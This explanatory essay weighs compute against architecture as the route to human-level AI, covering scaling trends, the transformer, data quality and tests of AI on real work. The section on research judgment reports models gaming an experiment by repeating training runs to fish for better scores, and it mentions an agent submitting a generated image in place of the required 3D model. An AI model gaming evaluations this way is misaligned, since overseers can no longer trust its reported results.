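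The computing used in training runs has been growing twice as fast as the chip supply. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth for leading language models at fivefold a year. Companies have managed this partly by training for longer, and Epoch AI found that the largest runs have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. The rest of the gap, another factor of about 1.4, has to come from putting a larger share of the world's chips into each run.

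Both of these sources of growth will run out. Training runs longer than about nine months are usually a poor investment, because a company that started later could use better chips and methods. On current trends, the largest runs will reach that length around 2027. The leading developers also can't keep increasing their share of the world's chips indefinitely. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and the five best-funded developers together probably used less than half. Once they use most of the world's AI computing, their total can grow only as fast as the chip supply, although they could still move some computing from serving customers to training.

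If training compute then grows only as fast as chip sales do now, it will take seven and a half years to increase a thousandfold. If methods also keep improving threefold a year, effective compute would increase a thousandfold in under three and a half years.

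## The argument that architecture is what remains

People who think only the architecture is missing assume that methods can improve without more computing, as forecasters who use effective compute usually do. They think hardware has already grown enough and the rest has to come from design. The strength of this claim depends on what they mean by architecture.

### Three senses of architecture

In the narrowest sense, architecture is how a network's units connect and what each does with its inputs. One example is the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 and which underlies today's language models. It lets each token of a text draw directly on every earlier token. The LSTM (long short-term memory), the leading design for language before that, processes one token at a time and compresses everything it has processed into a fixed number of values.

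People also use "architecture" for the way a system learns, including its training data. Two networks with the same structure can end up with very different abilities if one is trained only to predict the next token of web pages and the other is also trained with reinforcement learning, here meaning that it is given problems and rewarded for each correct answer.

In its broadest sense, architecture includes the system built around the model, such as its memory, its tools and the software that selects its input. The adapter that raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 changed only this surrounding system.

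If "architecture" includes all of this, the claim that architecture is missing means little more than that something other than hardware is missing. The claim is more interesting, and easier to test, if the word refers only to the network's structure and how it learns.

### The argument step by step

Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. Today's machines do at least as many operations per second as the brain.
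2. The brain shows that this many operations are enough for a human mind.
3. So what the machines lack is the right software.
4. That software is a new design, and training present designs further will not produce it.

On Carlsmith's central estimate, a single chip matches the brain in operations per second, but it falls short if modelling each neuron requires a separate deep network. A single chip also has far too little memory to represent the brain's synapses. A defender of the argument can avoid most of these problems by comparing the brain with a large data centre instead.

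The brain proves that a human mind can run on 20 watts. If the estimates of the brain's computing power are right, some program would give a computer that powerful the same abilities. But finding the program may take far more computing than running it, so its existence doesn't mean that anybody can find it.

If a machine is fast enough to think and still cannot, it lacks only the right program, but producing that program can require faster hardware. The fastest supercomputer of 2011 did about 10^16 FLOP/s and had more than enough memory to run GPT-4, so only the software was missing. Training GPT-4 on that machine at full speed would have taken 67 years.

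The first three steps don't support the fourth. Further training of present designs could also supply the missing software, and any argument that it won't has to be based on what current systems fail to learn. The fourth step could be true even if the first is false, in which case human-level AI would need both a new design and bigger machines.

### Fast enough in principle

By the mid-1970s, McCarthy was arguing about this with Hans Moravec, whose research he supervised. Moravec had calculated that human-level AI needed about 10^12 operations a second, while AI researchers' computers managed about 10^6. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, McCarthy (1976) replied that the ideas of the day might not be adequate even with a billion times the processing power, and that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if people programmed them well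 enough. A billion times the power would have been 10^15 operations a second, about half of what one B200 chip does now. Nobody has reached human-level AI by running the methods of 1976 on such a chip, so McCarthy was right to doubt that speed alone would be enough.

However, McCarthy also granted that "the shortest path to artificial intelligence may well include the million-fold increase" Moravec wanted. This concession is the most important part of the reply, because people often confuse the speed needed to run a mind with the speed needed to discover, by experiment, what program to run. A computer can be fast enough for the first and still far too slow for the second.

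In 2007 McCarthy still thought that human-level AI needed new fundamental ideas, and concluded that nobody could predict when it would arrive. His main example was chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second, and McCarthy thought this showed that its programmers did not understand how people play. He expected that better understanding would let programs play as well with far less computing. He was partly right. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second and played much better than Deep Blue, but its programmers had not worked out how people play either. AlphaZero learned from tens of millions of games against itself on thousands of specialised chips, so most of the computing was now done in training rather than during play.

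Yudkowsky's version of the argument depends less on hardware. He thinks the computing required for human-level AI falls as people learn more about building minds, so a large enough insight could make up for a shortage of chips at any time. His best-known historical example, Moravec's failed forecast of human-level AI by 2010, is weaker than the argument. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalled predicting enough power in a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030. He also wrote in 1998 that nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to imitate one person when millions of people were available. On that view, there was no reason to expect a supercomputer that reached brain speed in 2008 to think.

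Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, goes furthest in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He expects a different kind of AI to replace language models. Unlike them, it would not get its abilities from training data, and it would need very little computation to go from random weights to human level.

Byrnes bases this partly on how machine learning has developed. He thinks researchers quickly get close to the best efficiency an approach allows, and that larger gains come from switching approaches. For language models, he guesses that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018, beyond the transformer itself, have improved training efficiency by less than a factor of ten, or about 30% a year. He says he is far from expert on the subject and calls this history weak evidence. The human lifetime total of about 10^24 FLOP, a five-hundredth of the compute used to train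 Grok 4, gives his forecast some support, but nobody has built anything like the system he expects.

### Computing power as the pacemaker

Moravec thought that slow machines distorted AI research as well as delaying it. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), he wrote that computers were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow for the things people do best, such as seeing, and that this was "creating problems where there are none". He argued that researchers were working hard to avoid computing that the task required. In *Ripples and Puddles* (2000), he allowed that existing hardware might plausibly be enough for reasoning but called the idea "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second.

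Moravec's evidence was a thirty-year stall in the computing power available to AI programs. Between 1960 and 1990, computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful, but a typical AI program still ran at about a million instructions a second, because funding fell and more research groups shared it. He thought this explained why AI had made so little progress. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, and within a few years machines were reading print, transcribing speech and steering vans along motorways. Chess programs, which had access to supercomputers throughout the stall, improved steadily for forty years, with a handful of good ideas and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of positions they could examine.

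The contrast with chess is suggestive, but it isn't a controlled experiment. Hanson objected that chess was a problem where more speed obviously helped. Researchers in the 1990s also had better statistical methods and far more examples to learn from. Moravec had an answer to Hanson's objection, because he thought faster machines changed the methods themselves. When ordinary computers did 10 million instructions a second, programs for reading print used hand-built letter-shape detectors. Past 100 million, programs appeared that could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and later ones learned everything that way.

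In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, turned this pattern into a general rule: "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He argues that researchers plan as though the computing they have will stay the same, so they build in their own knowledge of the problem, which helps for a while. Then computing gets cheaper, and methods that can use more of it outperform theirs. In a 1970s speech-recognition contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, some entrants built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Statistical methods that used less of this knowledge and more computation beat them. Sutton describes a similar pattern in chess, Go and computer vision, and names search and learning as the two methods that seem to improve without limit as computing grows.

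Sutton was writing about which designs win, though people often quote him as though he had said that hardware is all that matters. He was arguing against something closer to McCarthy's hope that programmers would come to understand the mechanisms of thought and write them down. Sutton thinks the contents of minds are too complicated for that, and that people should build in only the methods for discovering them. He doesn't think today's systems have the right methods, either. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton* (2025) summarises his view that language models, however large they become, cannot learn on the job without a new architecture. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that he has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from experience, and that it is aiming for a mind with a trillion weights. So the best-known advocate of computing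 power also thinks the right design is missing, and he still expects to need a large network.

### What the transformer gained from scale

The transformer is the best test case available, because it was a new network structure and it did change AI. Ho and colleagues had estimated that the training computation language models needed for the same performance fell by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach, Alex Fogelson and their colleagues at MIT tried to measure how much the transformer and later inventions contributed to this gain.

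The researchers began with a small transformer, replaced modern components with older ones, and measured how much more computing the altered network needed to do equally well. Most of the components they tested made less than a twofold difference. All the tested changes together, including the switch from the LSTM, reduced the computing needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding published estimates for inventions they couldn't test still left the total under 100, far below 22,000.

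Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes, with between 1.6 million and 29 million weights, on the same web text. They scored each by its loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. About 1.9 units of loss will remain whatever the model, because text is never fully predictable. The rest fell steadily as the training computation C increased:

transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^−0.093

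LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^−0.067

Because the exponents differ, an LSTM needs computing proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39, to match a transformer trained with C FLOP. The transformer's advantage therefore grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4 times for each tenfold increase in its computing. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach one level of loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to the scale of leading models in 2017 gives a gap of about 77-fold. Transformers rebuilt with older components had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern 0.093, so years of refinements had hardly changed how well the design scales.

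The other change whose value grew with scale was a correction to how developers divided computing between model size and training text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised putting most of any extra computing into a larger model. By their formula, a developer with 100 times as much computing should make the model 29 times larger and the training text only 3.5 times longer. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that both should grow about equally, roughly tenfold each in this case, and trained a model called Chinchilla to show it. Following the old advice made little difference for small models but wasted more and more computing as models grew.

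Gundlach and colleagues extended all these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they took as typical of notable models in 2023. The gains multiply, so the table gives each one's share on a logarithmic scale.

| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| From Kaplan's recipe to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
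| Together | About 3,360-fold | 100% |

The two changes that depend on scale make up 88% of the total. The last row of changes includes a published estimate that mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, give a twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites studies that found larger gains from these designs, 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP in one and 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP in another, and found that the gains grew with scale. If those findings are right, more than 88% of the total depends on scale.

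The total of 3,360 is very uncertain. None of the experiments reached 10^18 FLOP, so the trends have to hold for at least another factor of 10,000 in compute. With the curves held fixed at 10^16 FLOP, the total falls to 485 if the difference between the exponents is 25% smaller than measured, and rises to about 36,000 if it is 25% larger. Researchers have also spent years learning to tune large transformers and hardly any time on large LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better than these did. The two scale-dependent changes remain the largest part of the gain under all these variations, and the gap also grows within the measured range.

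Both sides of the dispute can cite this result. A change in network structure brought most of the gain, as people who stress architecture would expect. But at 10^16 FLOP, all the changes together might have reduced the computation needed by only a factor of 20, less than the 32-fold improvement in chips over ten years if their performance doubles every two. A research group that never got bigger computers would have seen a modest improvement, while the largest companies saw one by a factor in the thousands.

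It also makes the measured rate of algorithmic progress depend on the design used as a baseline. Suppose a company keeps its design unchanged and trains larger models each year. Its methods appear to improve by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, because the design's advantage over the LSTM grows with model size, but they do not improve at all when measured against an ordinary transformer. Multiplying the 63% by the growth in computing therefore counts part of that growth twice.

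### Better data

In an informal 2026 newsletter article, Epoch AI guessed that the training computation needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. This estimate is well above the threefold rate in Epoch's earlier data, partly because it is meant to include everything developers do after the main phase of training.

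Published estimates of the gain range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year because the evidence is poor. Researchers usually compare how much computing it took to train models that reach the same benchmark score, but both figures are available for few models, and companies train some models to do well on the benchmarks. Statistical models of progress have tended to assume, falsely, that every developer has equally good methods at any given time. One critic calculated that, because of this assumption, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than one such estimate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much computing to train as GPT-3 but scores much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. This direct comparison implies a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year.

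If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3, released in late 2024, would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Epoch AI points out that the two networks don't look different enough to explain such a large improvement. Gains that grow with scale, as in Gundlach's study, may explain part of it. Epoch AI thinks better data explains a large part too.

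Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Developers used to train on web pages much as they found them. Now they filter the pages, pay experts to write material, and train on synthetic data, which is text written by other models. They also use distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the computing. Developers also spend billions of dollars a year on data, which they would be unlikely to do if it made little difference.

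In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026), Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han compared the gains from newer data and newer network recipes. They trained small models using combinations of published recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, then scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, the newer data reduced the computing needed by a factor of 12.0, and the newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so a good recipe did not need a particular set of data.

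Training Grok 4 took 50 million times as much computing as the largest of these runs, and the balance could be different at that size. A small model has limited capacity and does better if developers select its training data carefully, while a large one can learn from almost any data. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the data helped small training runs and hurt large ones. The benchmarks were also mostly multiple-choice questions in English, and quite different data might work best for a programming test.

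Byrnes tried a similar breakdown on nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2 and costs $73 to train. Training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000, or about 600 times as much. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, better tuning to the chips for 2.5 and better data for 8, which multiply to 600. These factors are guesses that fit the total, but they are consistent with Patel and Han's view that data mattered more than the network.

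If data is the main source of progress, the usual architecture argument is somewhat weaker, because better training data is not the missing design for a mind that its proponents usually mean. Better data also depends on hardware. The 3% figure for DistilBERT leaves out the compute used to train its teacher, and a company that wants synthetic data from a very capable model has to train and run that model first.

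### The cost of finding a better design

Even if a design is useful only on large machines, researchers might find it on small ones. To study how much computing past discoveries took, Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute listed 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the computing used in the experiments that each original paper reported (*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, 2025).

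About half of the innovations would still have been possible if every project had been limited to the amount of computing used to train GPT-2. About half would also have been possible on eight H100 chips, the same machine that trains nanochat in three hours. Nine of the 36 took a negligible number of operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation and could be checked without training a whole model. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. For example, a method for spreading a model across many chips used a system rated at 5 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

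Training all the models in the original transformer paper took only about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which a single B200 could do in under five hours at its full rating. This is good evidence that a small group with the right idea could still change the field. It gives less support to McCarthy's view that the computers of the late 1970s were fast enough, because at a million operations a second the same experiments would have taken more than a million years.

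Barnett's totals leave out failed or unpublished experiments, later tests of whether an idea still held in larger models, and methods that companies have not disclosed. On the other hand, researchers with less computing might have found more efficient ways to make the same discoveries. Barnett also counts every innovation equally, while Gundlach and colleagues found that most of them hardly matter. The two changes that mattered most in their study were the transformer, which took little computing to discover, and the Chinchilla correction, which took many large training runs because the mistake it corrected was barely visible in small ones.

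Discovery is also getting more expensive. Among innovations that took more than a trivial amount of computing, the operations needed for each have grown about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing a dollar buys has grown only about 1.3-fold. If the trend continues to 2028, a typical innovation will take 10^24 FLOP, as much as the central estimate for a human lifetime. Researchers may be using more computing because they have more. But Forethought suggests that bigger machines also help because, when a design's advantage grows with scale, more computing makes the advantage easier to notice. If nobody had invented the transformer until 2026, even a badly built one might beat an LSTM by a factor of 100, which would be hard to miss.

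### How far design and hardware can be separated

FLOP counts don't show some of the ways an architecture's performance depends on hardware. During training, a transformer can process all the tokens of a text at once. An LSTM has to finish each token before it starts the next, so it leaves many of the units idle on a chip with thousands of arithmetic units. The transformer was therefore better suited to the high-throughput machines that companies could buy. It would lose this advantage on a computer with a single very fast processor.

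Patel and Han think most work on networks since 2019 was valuable mainly because it let developers use far more computing without training runs breaking down or running out of memory. Byrnes gives an example of how such work makes it hard to separate gains from better methods and gains from more hardware. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' rated speed, then buys more chips, and delays between them bring that down to 40%. If its engineers find a way to get back to 60%, they can call this a 1.5-fold improvement in their methods, but from outside it looks as if the company only bought more chips.

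Reinforcement learning, the most important recent change in how models learn, also depended on earlier increases in scale. A model can learn from rewards only if it sometimes earns one, and Millidge notes that reinforcement learning became practical once language models were good enough to sometimes succeed on their own. The method was decades old, but it needed better starting models, which came from larger training runs and better data.

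Some gains come without more hardware. Epoch AI observes that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training computation, and Millidge sees signs that real changes to networks and training algorithms have begun to matter more than they did between 2022 and 2024. Nobody has yet measured how much these changes depend on scale.

Architecture can be separated from hardware when the question is whether some program would give today's largest machines a human-level mind. One probably would, and McCarthy may even have been right to say something similar about much older machines. But how people will get that program depends on both, because the largest known improvement in network structure brought most of its gains on machines that had not yet been built when it appeared. A design that learned as much as a person does from 10^24 FLOP would break this pattern, because it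 would need no new hardware. Nothing like it has appeared so far, so the case for expecting one has to come from what present systems cannot do.

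## What current AI systems lack

Any list of what AI cannot do goes out of date within months. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, which makes Claude, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that limits how far the number of primes up to any point can stray from a standard estimate. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians checked the proof with several programs the next day and confirmed that every step was valid.

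OpenAI's system had already proved a result on the Yang–Mills problem, a question about the equations of particle physics. The written proof is 1,147 pages long, according to Linford (2026) in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*. Yang–Mills and Navier–Stokes are both among the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each.

Software engineers report similar progress on long tasks. According to The Decoder, Claude Fable 5 took one day at the payments company Stripe to finish a change to 50 million lines of code that would have taken a team more than two months. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the newer model took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check.

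These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that language models only rearrange what they have read. However, they all come from fields where a machine can check much of the work, and most paid work has no such checker. The proof checker Lean can verify a proof, and automated tests can check a program, so a model can make thousands of attempts and keep the ones that succeed.

### Two tests on real work

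*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on ordinary paid work, using 240 projects that human professionals had already completed. The projects cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and three people compare its work with the professional's. The agent succeeds if at least two of them think a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good.

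The best agent in October 2025 succeeded on six of the 240 projects (2.5%). The mid-2026 results in this table come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and Anthropic published the November results.

| Agent | Date | Projects completed acceptably |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Mid-2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Mid-2026 | 15.8% |
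| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | About 21% each |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

Part of the rise came from improvements to the software around the models, none of which required a new kind of network. In the mid-2026 tests, each agent had a desktop computer with over 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticised the work as a demanding client would, and the first revised it until the critic accepted it or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety found this useful because agents tend to overrate their own output.

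Many of the 2025 failures were crude. Evaluators marked 46% of the agents' submissions as poor quality, 36% as incomplete and 18% as containing corrupted files. Some later failures were harder to spot. GPT-5.5, for example, submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the picture came from an image generator, and the 3D model it was supposed to show was untextured and misshapen.

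The agents succeeded about as often, or slightly more often, on projects that had taken people longer. They took minutes to finish some coding and digital art projects that would take people hours, but failed at jobs that people do more quickly, such as transcribing music. This is some evidence against the idea that AI simply needs to keep going for longer.

Even a score of 100% would not show that an AI had reached human level, because the index leaves out work that involves talking to clients or being part of a team. But a typical professional might also score below 100%, because a second human freelancer would probably not match the first on every project.

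Epoch AI ran a smaller test of AI models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October version, which had 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and experiment design. Six models each got about as much background as a new employee, plus a workspace and a Google account. They had one attempt at each task and no human help.

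The best-performing models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI sets for human work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) still counts this as a failure, because a manager would have rejected every submission or sent it back for changes. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two newer ones in its title, met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre.

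The "none on any task" result understates how much of an Epoch AI researcher's work AI can do, because Epoch AI removes tasks that models have mastered. For example, it had already dropped a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and staff now partly automate that step. The result does show that AI can't yet replace an Epoch AI researcher.

Neither test shows whether the remaining failures come from the models' design. Looking separately at each ability that critics say is missing helps answer that question.

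### Learning after training

Current language models generally lack continual learning, which means learning from experience throughout use without losing earlier abilities. A new employee usually gets better at the job over several months, but a language model's weights normally stop changing when its training ends.

A model could keep learning if it were trained while it works, but networks tend to lose old skills when they train only on new material, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated it in 1989 with a small network that learned to add one to other digits, then lost this ability as it learned to add two.

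Language models get around the problem by using text as a temporary memory. A model's context is all the text it can draw on when it writes its next token. By early 2026, leading models could take in about a million tokens, or 750,000 words, which is about 78 hours of speech at 160 words a minute. Agents can also write notes to files and read them later. Keeping earlier text available can help a great deal, as when an adapter preserved GPT-6 Astra's earlier reasoning on ARC-AGI-3.

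Notes do not capture everything a person learns from practice. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel illustrated this in a 2025 essay with an imaginary saxophone teacher who gives each student one attempt. When the student fails, the teacher writes down what went wrong and hands the notes to the next student, who has also never played. The notes could become very good without anyone learning to play the saxophone.

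Some researchers have tried to let models update their own weights. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT had a model with 7 billion weights read a passage, write study material about it and train on that material. The model then answered questions about the passage without seeing it. Its accuracy rose from about 33% to 47%, but as it studied more passages, it got worse at questions about the earlier ones.

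Companies also release new versions every few months or even weeks, which is a slow kind of continual learning. But every customer gets the same weights, so somebody still has to describe in the context how a particular office likes its reports.

So scale and surrounding software have narrowed this gap but not closed it. Of the four proposed gaps, a new learning method seems most likely to matter for this one, and Sutton's company, Oak Lab, is working on it. The gap may matter less commercially if a long context is enough for most jobs. Epoch AI's test can't settle this, because each model had only one attempt and so no chance to improve.

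### Learning from few examples

AI needs far more examples than a person does during training, but the gap is much smaller once the model is finished.

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 showed that a large language model could often pick up a task from a few examples in its context, with no change to its weights. Models took longer to do well on puzzles designed to test this kind of learning. In ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet published in 2019, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, scored about 5%. At the end of that year OpenAI's o3, trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, scored 76%, or 88% with much more computing power. Models have since done well on the interactive ARC-AGI-3 too.

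Models do less well on new video games. Mantell and Stewart report tests on Slay the Spire 2, a strategy game released in 2026, so the models' training data contained relatively little about it. GPT-6 Astra won 35% of its games at the hardest setting, compared with about 95% for top human players. Those players have practised a lot, though, so this is not a clean comparison of how well people and models learn from the same experience.

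Training a model from scratch still uses data very inefficiently. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on 15 trillion tokens. That is 50 times as many as GPT-3 was trained on and, by Cotra's measure, about 5,000 lifetimes of reading. Models have become better at learning from a few examples partly by being trained on far more text beforehand.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, thinks this inefficiency is a sign of a fundamental problem. In a November 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that models generalise much worse than people, meaning that they apply less of what they learn to new situations. He compared them to a student who becomes excellent at competitive programming by practising for 10,000 hours, and said that a student who does nearly as well after 100 hours will probably have the better career.

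Sutskever called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He said the field was returning to research, now with big computers. He soon added that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but that something important would still be missing.

Sutskever accepts that evolution gave people a head start in vision and movement. He finds evolution a less convincing explanation for how people learn reading, mathematics and programming, because these skills are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. A teenager who learns to program from one textbook seems to have a better general way of learning than current AI systems do. This argument is good but not decisive, because mathematics and programming may reuse older abilities with language, space and planning.

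The major new results in mathematics show that learning inefficiently has not kept AI below human level in fields where developers can supply enough practice. These results are compatible with Sutskever's view, because a system can solve problems that defeated every mathematician and still have needed far more training than any of them.

### A model of the physical world

A world model is an internal representation that lets a system predict what will happen next, including the effects of its own actions. For example, a person uses one when they move a full cup slowly because they expect it to spill if they move it quickly.

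Yann LeCun, who helped develop modern neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, argues that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence because text contains too little information about how the world behaves. He left Meta to found Advanced Machine Intelligence, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026 to build systems around world models.

He often supports this with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 5.8 × 10^7 seconds. If the two optic nerves together carry about 2 million bytes a second, the child has received roughly 10^14 bytes of visual data. Llama 3's training text is about 6 × 10^13 bytes, at four bytes a token. By this estimate, the child has received more data than the model, even though its training text would take a person thousands of lifetimes to read.

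The calculation partly undermines the claim that people learn from very little data. If visual data counts, children need plenty of data too, and language models may lack the right data rather than a better way of learning. But that much visual data can't be essential, since people blind from birth grow up with normal intelligence. They still act on the world and feel the results, which text alone does not provide.

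LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A model that predicts video pixel by pixel uses much of its capacity on unpredictable details, such as the movement of individual leaves. A JEPA converts each part of a video into a list of numbers that summarises it, then learns to predict the summary of a hidden part from the summaries of the rest, so it can ignore such details. In 2025 LeCun and colleagues at Meta trained one, V-JEPA 2, on over a million hours of video and then on just 62 hours of robot recordings. It could plan robot-arm movements in laboratories that were not in those recordings, and it succeeded in 65% to 80% of attempts to pick up an unfamiliar object and put it somewhere else.

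Researchers can test whether ordinary language models also form world models. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal numbers, and changing those numbers changed which moves it predicted.

In a 2024 study, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on directions for taxi journeys in New York. It gave valid routes almost every time, but the street map implied by its answers contained roads that do not exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, the share of valid routes fell from nearly 100% to 67%. The network had not learned enough about the city to cope with detours.

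Larger models have since made progress in the physical world. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes Anthropic's report that Fable 5.2 can control robots even on tasks it was never explicitly trained for. In demonstrations, it unscrewed a bottle cap and solved a puzzle cube. On RoboDojo, a test in which a system controls a simulated two-armed robot from camera images, it beat the other leading general models and most systems built specifically for robots. Alex Albert of Anthropic predicted that "robotics will fall to the bitter lesson too", referring to the idea that general methods using more computation eventually outperform specialized ones.

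This is evidence against the strong claim that a language model cannot learn to act physically. It does not show that one can do a plumber's job, and some specialised robot systems still did better. In the Remote Labor Index, agents in 2025 produced houses whose appearance changed from one 3D view to the next, a basic failure to keep track of a single object. By mid-2026 their 3D models were more detailed and their floor plans more accurate, though still below professional quality. The gap has been narrowing as general models are trained further, and it is too early to say whether LeCun's design would close it faster.

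### Knowing which findings matter

A good researcher can tell which results are important, which are trivial and which are probably mistakes. Current models are weak at this, even when they can carry out each step of the work.

In one of Epoch AI's tasks, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models. It capped their output so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A careful employee would have recognised a fault in the setup. In the November tests, Hong found that models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts, and that they preferred their own output to better human work.

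AI research is a harder test. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time to invent a better way of training language models. The researchers compared the results with a recent human invention, in which a model learns from its own past mistakes. Neither AI model had seen the paper describing it. After the researchers allowed for the slower training of Sol's method and excluded score improvements that came from repeated runs, Sol achieved at most 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5 achieved none.

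Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a higher score. Fable 5 described its own repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Newer models whose training data probably included the human paper also failed to match it, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty. However, the comparison used a single, conveniently chosen paper, and another might have been easier or harder to match.

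The Riemann proof shows a milder form of the same pattern. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting to one where he thought two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Alpöge supplied much of the direction, but Claude's contribution went well beyond filling in routine steps.

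Poor judgment may come from training rather than architecture. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can score each answer, and no program can reliably score how interesting a finding is. The Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index. Even after the researchers had adjusted it to match human ratings of older models, it gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human judges. A model trained on such a judge's scores could learn to produce work that passes the judge but that people would reject.

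However, the same judge put the models in nearly the right order. Training often needs only a comparison between two answers, so an unreliable judge can still be useful if people keep checking what it rewards. The rise from 65% for Fable 5.1 to 82% for Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's work suggests that developers are improving judgment, but they keep most of their methods secret.

### Whether present methods will be enough

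Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, argues that neural networks need to work with symbolic systems, programs that handle explicit rules and facts. In 2025 he argued that the field had begun to prove him right without admitting it, because newer models did better when they could write and run ordinary code. He also thinks language models lack dependable world models and that AI should start with some built-in knowledge, as babies seem to.

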